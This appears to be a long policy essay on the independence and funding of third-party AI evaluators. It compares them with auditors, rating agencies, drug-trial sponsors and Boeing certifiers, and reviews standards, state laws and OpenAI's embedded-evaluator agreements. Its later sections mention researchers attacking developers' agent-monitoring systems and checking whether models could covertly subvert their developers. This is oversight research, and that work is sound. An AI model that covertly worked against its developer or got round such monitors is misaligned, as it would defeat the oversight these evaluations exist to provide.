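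Truthful reports reduced pollution because the regulator could shut a factory down. Third-party AI evaluators have no vote on a release, so more candid reports from them might have less effect.

An experiment on AI evaluators could start with the psychological effects, which researchers can study without a regulator. They could give evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, including planted faults, and tell a random half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a public fund had. Each evaluator would write a report for the client and then a private estimate of the risk, with a bonus for accuracy. If only the reports differed between the groups, the evaluators would be leaving out some of what they believed. If the private estimates differed too, their judgement would be biased.

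An experiment needs more evaluators to detect a smaller effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual level of significance, each group needs about 16/d² people. Detecting an effect as large as the largest among the forensic experts would require about 22 evaluators per group. Detecting one like that among the professional auditors would require about 117 per group, which could be a large share of the people who do this work.

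## Inspectors, rating agencies and sponsored research: observational studies

Apart from the pollution auditors in Gujarat, few people in the experiments on evaluators had fees or a career at risk. Records of working auditors, rating agencies and drug researchers cover decades of decisions with real money at stake. But nobody assigned them to their clients at random, so differences in their decisions may have causes other than knowledge or pay.

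### Auditors who know an industry

Large accounting firms organise their auditors by industry, on the theory that someone who has audited ten airlines will notice an odd entry in the accounts of the eleventh. Reichelt and Wang (2010), in *National and Office-Specific Measures of Auditor Industry Expertise*, tested whether specialists do better audits. They couldn't observe what auditors knew, so they used market share as a proxy for expertise. In their main measure, a firm counted as a specialist if it had the largest share of an industry's audits by a clear margin, either nationally or in the client's city.

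They couldn't observe the quality of an audit either. A common substitute is the size of a company's abnormal accruals. Accruals are accounting entries for income and costs that don't coincide with a cash payment. They are abnormal when they differ from what the company's sales, equipment and profits would predict. Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers shifted profits from one year to another and the auditor let them.

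Reichelt and Wang found the lowest abnormal accruals among clients whose auditor led the industry both nationally and locally. These auditors were also more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that a company may not survive. Clients dread this warning, so the result suggests auditors who know an industry well are at least as willing as others to report bad news.

But specialists also have different clients. *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?* (Minutti-Meza, 2013) compared specialists' clients only with similar companies that had other auditors, and found no evidence of a difference in audit quality. An earlier version (Minutti-Meza, 2010) describes the method in detail. The two companies in each pair came from the same industry, closed their accounts in the same month and differed by no more than 50 per cent in total assets. From the companies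 that met these criteria, Minutti-Meza chose the one whose share price had moved most closely with the client's over the previous four years.

Before matching, specialists' clients had abnormal accruals that were lower by 0.26 to 0.37 per cent of assets, even after the usual statistical adjustments for size and profit. After matching, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The raw figures for going-concern warnings make national specialists look lenient because their clients were larger and more profitable, and so less likely to fail. National specialists gave the warning to 4.3 per cent of their clients, and other auditors gave it to 10.2 per cent.

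In a simulation, Minutti-Meza also assigned all the companies at random to five imaginary auditors, labelled as specialists those with the largest share of an industry, and repeated the usual analysis. The imaginary specialists had no expertise, yet they appeared to do better audits in 97.4 per cent of 1,000 runs. Their average advantage was 0.25 per cent of assets, close to that of the real specialists. The labels mostly went to auditors that had drawn the largest companies, which tend to have low abnormal accruals whoever audits them. The test doesn't fully rule out an effect of real expertise, because real specialists had audited many of those large companies.

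Another test used the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors. Among 393 of these clients, moving to or from a specialist made no detectable difference to the accounts. However, many of Andersen's staff moved to the new firms and continued to audit the same clients, so in some cases the audit had changed little.

Minutti-Meza's results show that market share is a poor way to measure the benefit of industry knowledge, but he does not conclude that the knowledge is useless. A firm with a small market share may employ people who know the industry very well, and he cites laboratory studies in which auditors with industry knowledge were better at finding errors and assessing risk. A league table of AI evaluators would have the same measurement problem. A group that tested mostly well-protected models would have fewer missed problems on its record than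 one that tested riskier models, even if both were equally good. A fair comparison would need several evaluators to assess the same model.

### Return visits to factories

Clothing and electronics brands pay "social auditors" to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. These audits sometimes fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

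Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, all by one large auditing company. They knew each auditor's training and experience, and counted only violations that the company's auditors were supposed to interpret the same way everywhere, such as child labour or blocked exits. Because the company had audited every factory at least twice, they could compare audits of the same factory. This avoids much of the problem with the accounting studies, since lasting differences in how dangerous factories are can't be mistaken for differences between audit teams.

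Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The table shows how this number varied with the team's make-up and with who paid for the audit, adjusted for the other features.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more training course taken by the best-trained member | +0.14 |
| All women, compared with all men | +0.35 |
| At least one member had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
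| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | −0.6 |

Training in audit skills, such as how to spot a falsified payroll, was associated with more reported violations. Neither a graduate degree nor training by the brand in its own standards and procedures made a detectable difference. This suggests that AI evaluators may benefit more from practical training in how to find problems than from a briefing by the client.

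More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. The published coefficients, which are rounded, imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would report about 28 per cent more violations than a team of complete newcomers, and that the increase would stop after roughly nine years of service. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn, for instance, how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit.

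Knowledge of the particular factory had the opposite association. If any member of the team had been there before, the team reported about 4 per cent fewer violations, even after the researchers allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Short and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which they can't separate with their data. Returning auditors may concentrate on the kinds of problem they found last time and overlook new ones, which would lower the detection rate. Or they may have become friendly with the managers and give them the benefit of the doubt, which would lower the reporting rate.

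Some of the missing 4 per cent may also have a more innocent explanation, because the study counts the violations that auditors reported and nobody checked how many there really were. An auditor who knows a factory may leave out trivial or mistaken complaints that a newcomer would write down. Earlier research on government inspectors found that new ones tend to cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which breaches are dangerous.

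The effect is small even if all of it was leniency. In the earlier invented example, embedded evaluators lost their advantage over outsiders only if they stayed silent about more than a third of the problems they found. But evaluators embedded in an AI company share an office with its staff for months, whereas a social auditor visits only briefly. The factory study is better evidence that familiarity can weaken scrutiny than of how much it would do so for embedded evaluators.

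Payment had about twice the effect of familiarity. Short and colleagues' interviews suggest that brands decided who would pay without regard to how well a factory was run, which makes it less likely that the better factories were the ones paying for their own audits. But a brand that pays for an audit may care more about the result and ask for a stricter inspection. The researchers adjusted for the brand's home country, but this would not remove differences between individual brands.

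The 8 per cent gap is much smaller than the improvement in Gujarat, where the reform also changed who chose the auditors and who checked their work. In the factory study, the brands nearly always chose which factories to audit, even when the factories paid. This gave factories less power to reward lenient auditors, which may explain why payment alone had only a modest effect.

### When bond issuers began to pay

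Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

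Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average increase in S&P's ratings at about 20 per cent of a rating category, which is equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. The better rating lowered the interest on an average bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to earn it a high fee, or whose issuers had weak credit and so more need of a good rating. If S&P had simply adopted a more generous method, all its ratings should have risen.

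However, a paid contract also gives a rating agency regular access to information that isn't public, so S&P's ratings could have risen because it learned reassuring things about some borrowers. After the change, the ratings of agencies that charged issuers predicted default better and earlier than before, relative to those of agencies that investors paid, which supports this explanation. Extra information would also matter most for weak borrowers, whose prospects are hardest to judge from outside, so the pattern in S&P's increases fits both explanations.

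Payment by issuers may have given S&P better information and also made its ratings more generous, in which case ending the payments would have removed some bias and some information. AI companies, however, can give an evaluator access to internal documents without paying it, as Anthropic does with METR.

Investors who pay for ratings have their own interests, since those who already own a bond want its rating to be high. In an experiment reported in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings were biased towards their client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. An insurer that paid for AI evaluations would also have interests to protect, so changing who pays changes the direction of the bias but may not remove it.

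### Drug companies and their trials

Drug manufacturers pay for many of the trials of their own products. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

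Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results. Readers of system cards might face a similar problem if a summary is more favourable than the data justify, even though the data are accurate.

The review has much less evidence on harm. Only four papers compared how often studies reported results on harm that favoured the sponsor, and the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.64 and 2.93. These papers therefore don't show whether sponsors play down harm, which is the question closest to the one about AI evaluators.

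The James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical research, describes a study by Chan and colleagues that compared 274 trial plans submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s with any reports later published. The trial researchers were less likely to report harms publicly when significant harms were more common. They denied suppressing any data, despite clear evidence that they had.

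Poor methods don't explain the more favorable results of sponsored trials. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or in several other standard measures of quality. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). An auditor who checked only whether each trial followed good practice would find little wrong.

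Selective publication can produce a gap like this even if every trial is sound and accurately reported. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, and the drug comes out ahead in 10 of them by chance. If the company publishes those 10 and only four of the others, readers will see that the drug won 10 of 14 trials, or 71 per cent.

Comparing a drug with a weak treatment has a similar effect. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an earlier review of 30 studies, gives inappropriate comparison treatments and selective publication as explanations for the gap. Companies might also mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce favourable results without any bias.

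*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separated these explanations by looking at trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the manufacturer of the antidepressant Effexor paid for 14 trials against its competitor Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in only one.

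Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, according to the February 2024 version of Oostrom's paper. The trials being compared tested the same treatments, so the choice of drug or comparison drug can't explain the difference. Trials with different sponsors also had similar lengths, doses and patients, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result. Most of the advantage disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials, so selective publication explains most of the gap for these drugs, although some differences in design may not appear in the records.

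In 2005, leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance to be published. Oostrom found that the sponsors' advantage was smaller after that, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other things also changed around then, including attitudes to openness, so registration may not be the only cause.

For AI, this evidence bears more on a developer's freedom to choose what it publishes than on the honesty of the people who run the tests. A developer can test many checkpoints with many methods and describe only some of the results. A public list of planned tests, drawn up before anyone runs them, would let readers notice which results were missing, but it would not reveal a danger that nobody planned to test for.

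### Boeing's own certifiers

An aircraft needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, before it can carry passengers. The FAA lets employees of the manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives. They have inside knowledge of the aircraft and owe a duty to the regulator, but Boeing pays their salaries.

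The FAA says it delegates because it lacks the staff and because the people who design an aircraft know it best. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told a Senate hearing that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. AI companies make a similar case for testing their own models.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty technical assumptions, production pressure, secretive management and weak oversight by the FAA.

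Some of these were failures of knowledge. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft well but made a fatal error about how people would use it. They assumed that pilots would react quickly if MCAS activated by mistake, without knowing what a surprised crew does in the first few seconds.

In other cases, people at Boeing knew about a problem and the regulator did not. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee's staff documented several occasions when authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside the company but not with the FAA, and the design did not change enough. A Boeing test pilot had taken about ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, where federal guidelines assume four seconds or less, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share this result with the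 FAA, and no rule required it to.

In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Fear of reporting was therefore common two years before the first crash, though the survey didn't measure how many findings representatives withheld under pressure. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, after the crashes.

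The House committee's staff also concluded that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). Those experts had no salary or shares from Boeing and reported what they found, but the people with authority ignored them. A completely independent AI evaluator could be ignored in the same way.

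The investigation started from two disasters and worked backwards, which limits what it can show about delegation. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, it is nearly universal for manufacturers' employees to do certification work. Most of the aircraft they certify do not crash. To estimate the effect of delegation, researchers would have to compare similar parts certified by employees and by outsiders, including parts that never caused trouble. In addition, one party's staff produced the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

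### Inspectors who work on site

The examiners stationed inside large American banks work for the government, so they resemble the outsiders now embedded in AI companies more closely than Boeing's representatives do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, why its examiners had not done more to prevent it. He and a small team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff.

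Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes examiners who deferred too much to the banks and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up, which would lower both detection and reporting. A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, and one interviewee claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that was typical, rotating examiners every few years would be far too slow to prevent it.

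But Beim also heard that employees were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. Those pressures came from inside the regulator, so examiners who visited the banks once a year would have faced them too. Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices. His account of how deference develops is believable, but it doesn't measure how much of that deference came from working inside the banks.

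The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Its rules normally limit them to seven years at the same site, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. This gives an inspector time to learn how the plant works and then brings in someone without the same friendships or assumptions.

No published study seems to have tested whether the seven-year limit makes inspectors report more. A useful study would compare the number and seriousness of findings in the last year of one inspector's term with those in the first year of the next inspector's term. Researchers would also have to check whether any extra findings by the new inspector mattered, since newcomers may report trivial faults more often.

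The factory audits are the best indirect evidence for rotation. Short and colleagues recommend that auditing companies regularly change the individuals they send, which would let the company keep its accumulated knowledge. By contrast, California requires businesses that report greenhouse gas emissions to change verification companies every six years. Research on requiring companies to change accounting firms has given conflicting results.

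An AI evaluator could keep some knowledge by replacing members of an embedded team one at a time. In the factory study, though, a team counted as familiar if even one member had visited before, and such teams reported fewer violations on average. The study can't show whether adding a newcomer to a familiar team restores its vigilance, and the newcomer may adopt a colleague's view of which problems matter.

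How long an evaluator should stay in one posting depends on how quickly each kind of knowledge becomes useful and then goes out of date. A reactor changes slowly, so what an inspector learns in the first year still helps in the sixth. An AI company may replace its leading model and the tools around it several times in one year. A seven-year term copied from nuclear power would therefore give an evaluator plenty of time to form friendships at the company, while much of what they learned at the start would no longer apply.

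### Standards, liability and later checks

In all these industries, an evaluator's work could be checked against a standard. A factory exit is either blocked or clear, and an accountant who approves false figures has broken published rules. AI companies write many of their own safety thresholds, and there is no agreed test for the important judgements, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk. Like the forensic psychologists, an AI evaluator under pressure therefore has more room to be generous without saying anything false, so the modest effects in the factory study could understate the problem in AI.

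Vague standards also make bias harder to measure. Short and colleagues left out violations that auditors interpreted differently from country to country. A similar study of AI evaluations would have to leave out many of the judgements that matter most for a release.

Legal liability gives some evaluators a reason to resist their clients. Investors can sue an accounting firm over a negligent audit, and a firm can lose its whole business after a scandal, as Arthur Andersen did. AI evaluation is too new to have a comparable body of law or a licence that regulators can withdraw. If liability restrains bias among accountants, evidence from accounting will understate the conflicts of AI evaluators. Liability can also make people cautious about what they put in writing, so its absence might let some AI evaluators speak more freely.

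In the other industries, people can often check a judgement later. It becomes clear within a few years whether a borrower has repaid, and researchers can repeat a drug trial with different funding. Economists could use such outcomes to ask whether the agencies that charged issuers were merely generous or also better informed. OpenAI's forecasts show that, for common kinds of AI misbehaviour, such checks are possible within months of a release. A judgement that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon is much harder to check, because years may well pass without an attack even if the judgement was wrong.

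AI evaluators have one advantage over factory inspectors, who can never repeat a visit under the same conditions. If a developer keeps the exact version of a model and its safeguards, then long after the release a second team can look for problems that the first missed or left out, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

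## Who pays AI evaluators, and on what terms: funding maps, standards and contracts

A second team can repeat an evaluation only if somebody pays for its work and the developer lets it use the model. Private contracts usually set the terms for both, so outsiders have to piece those terms together from what evaluators, funders and developers choose to publish.

### Tracing 519 evaluations

A 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, linked every evaluation cited in 75 published system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68 per cent were internal. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

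The funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The researchers found it significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Chance alone would produce some concentration. If 40 grants were assigned at random to 20 funders, the average funder would make two, but the busiest would typically make about five. The concentration matters even when none of the funders is a developer, because an evaluator who disappoints one of them has few others to turn to.

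The map shows only disclosed links. An evaluator with a secret contract would look independent on it, so the number who receive money from developers is a minimum. The 68 per cent figure also depends on disclosure, because developers decide which tests a system card mentions. They may leave out an outside test that went badly, which would make outside tests look rarer than they are, or many routine internal tests, which would make outside tests look more common. Counting evaluations also gives an automated overnight test the same weight as weeks of expert work.

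The study doesn't show whether developers' money changed any result. To find out, researchers would have to compare what paid and unpaid evaluators reported about the same model, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs with different sponsors.

### What each kind of funding leaves in place

Some evaluators openly charge developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and that Apollo will generally ask for the market rate until the field has something better. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result. It also takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can't use them to reward a favourable report.

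Apollo can still lose a client. If all clients pay equal fees, an accounting firm with 1,000 clients loses 0.1 per cent of its revenue when an offended client leaves, while an evaluator whose only clients are five developers loses 20 per cent. There are few other frontier developers who could replace that revenue.

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small technical contract with the European AI Office, and it declines donations from frontier AI companies' employees. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that stopped providing them would disrupt that other work too.

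In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish resources that an evaluator controls from resources that a provider can take back. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control. In twelve African AI evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the definition, because they count an evaluator as independent only if it can carry on without risking its access to infrastructure.

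The distinction is still useful for METR, which the study didn't cover. METR keeps grants it has already received, but a developer could end its free access at any time. With more donations, METR could buy tokens for public models, but not access to unreleased ones.

Investors are another source of money. In January 2026 Apollo Research separated from its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had handled its finances, and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Such a company can sell shares to investors, who earn a return when its sales grow or somebody buys it. For an AI evaluator, AI developers are the obvious customers and the most likely buyers of the company.

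*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, and it is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Its owners have shown that they can refuse an offer, but the possibility of another bid gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

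Public funding frees evaluators from relying on developers' fees and removes the prospect of a takeover. But a government may want its own AI industry to prosper, and its priorities can change with an election. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing AI evaluators might need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

Public institutes can also depend on one another. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the test. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models. An institute that contributes tasks without running the models helps decide what the test covers but has to trust its partners for the results.

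### Paying into a common fund

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into one AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial money. No evaluator would need a fee from the company it was assessing. But all evaluators would depend on a fund started by the developers' industry body, and developers share an interest in mild reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) puts confirming developers' safety claims first among the uses of outside assessment, ahead of independent methods and extra expertise. An evaluator asked to confirm a developer's claims may not look for dangers the developer has made no claims about.

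Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory fees instead. An administrator would collect the fees, choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis by going to another rating agency when one refused them a top grade. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto that work. The plan resembles the Gujarat reform, which also used assigned auditors, a central pool of money and re-checks.

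Existing funds show why it matters whether companies are required to contribute. Meta created an irrevocable trust, initially worth $130 million over six years, for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' consent. Meta cannot take the money back, but the Board still relies on the company's goodwill to top up the trust. By contrast, American law obliges listed companies to pay for the body that oversees their auditors. A compulsory fund for AI evaluation would also need legislation.

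### Rules about access and rules about money

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be free to ask the model anything, and ideally should have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. These conditions are meant to raise the detection rate, which falls when evaluators have as little time as the four days SecureBio had with Astra.

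Evaluators may need more than access to the model. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI notes that an agent's results also depend on its "harness", the software that controls its tools and helps it keep track of information and recover from mistakes. An evaluator who tests the right model with a poor harness could conclude that an agent is harmless when customers will get a much more capable one.

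To protect candour, AEF-1 also lets evaluators control how they present their results and says that nobody should assess a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. Given Moore and colleagues' results on sincere bias, the rule on shares may lead evaluators to find more problems as well as report more of them. But it doesn't cover evaluators who hope to work for the company later.

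In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They would also require disclosure of financial relationships and standardise auditors' terms so that companies couldn't shop around for easier ones. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet provide the highest level. The proposal has more than 40 authors, including some from METR, Apollo and other groups that could get more work if companies adopted it. The paper lists these affiliations at the front, so readers can at least take them into account.

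METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Given the experiments on disclosure, reducing conflicts probably does more good than disclosing them.

Even if rules require evaluators to be competent, their competence still has to be measured. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without identifying them. Suppose an administrator plants ten faults in models under evaluation and six appear in the evaluators' final reports. The evaluators may have missed the other four, or found them but left them out, so the exercise estimates the detection rate multiplied by the reporting rate. It would overstate candour if evaluators could guess which faults were planted, because they could report those without offending anyone.

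They also propose that evaluators record a plan before testing and document every later change, similar to how drug trials are registered. They want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, because otherwise a developer could withhold records an evaluator needed and still receive a report that mentioned no problem.

### What the law requires

Some of these ideas have reached legislation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models.

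Illinois passed a law, SB 315, that will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with its main requirements. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But the developer presumably chooses and pays the auditor it hires. A strict reading of "financially independent" would therefore disqualify anyone who accepted the fee. If the term excludes only other ties, such as shares, the auditor still has a financial interest in being hired again the next year.

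A compliance audit can also miss a danger. The Illinois law requires developers to publish a safety framework, but a company could publish everything required and still have weak safeguards.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate qualified groups as "independent verification organisations" but doesn't require developers to use one. Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five such organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable to them, which may increase the pressure on evaluators.

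Two federal proposals had not become law as of October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed organisation every six months. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Evaluators could then publish harsh findings without fear of being sued by a developer, but they would also be free of the legal liability that gives accountants one reason to resist their clients.

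The table sorts the main rules by the rate that they are most likely to raise.

| Rule | Status | For the detection rate | For the reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Access, computing power and time | Control over presentation; no direct shareholdings |
| METR's policy | Its own rules | | No money from AI companies; disclosure of remaining conflicts |
| Apollo's policy | Its own rules | | Pay that doesn't depend on results; no assessors with a financial interest |
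| EU Code of Practice | Applies to signatories | "Adequately qualified" evaluators | "Independent" evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | "Competent" auditors | "Financially independent" auditors |
| California SB 813 | Law, but developers need not take part | Expertise and documented methods | Independence |

### The case for working inside a developer

Even a qualified evaluator without conflicts of interest can't assess a company's internal systems from outside. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Evaluators on site can examine sensitive systems under physical security controls that a remote connection lacks. When a result surprises them, they can ask the engineer who built the system. If contracts are already in place,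 they can start work right after an incident instead of negotiating for access.

The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

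Developers have reasons for such caution. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their assessment, or improper conduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Hosting them also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these problems by supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take off site. But one of the main reasons for putting evaluators on site is to find something unexpected, and each of these measures can make that harder.

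Kalkar and colleagues object to the overall direction of this effort because they fear that evaluators who get used to working on developers' terms will mostly answer developers' questions. They also point out that developers have only part of the relevant information. Businesses that deploy a model have much of the information about what happens in use, and often nobody collects it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside software company for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records.

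An evaluator working in an AI company's office can learn how the company uses its own agents, but would have to visit a hospital or a benefits office to learn how people use the model there.

### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research group Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement as offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

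Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months to check whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and expects to test the monitoring system again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

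METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't see what OpenAI has withheld, so it will often have to take the company's word for the reason.

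The strictest terms restrict Apollo's contact with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may speak, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem must therefore expect OpenAI to find out. After the October dismissals, some employees may prefer to say nothing, which could lower Apollo's detection rate.

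Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish the finding if the logs show the gap. If there are no logs, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip at a time when, as ITPro reported, California was suing the company over its safety record. But it also keeps true statements that have no written record out of the published report, although Apollo can still pass them on to OpenAI's managers.

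OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't redact a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They, by contrast, couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

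The table compares Apollo's terms with those that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four claims about models covertly subverting their developer | At least the monitoring of internal agents, agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
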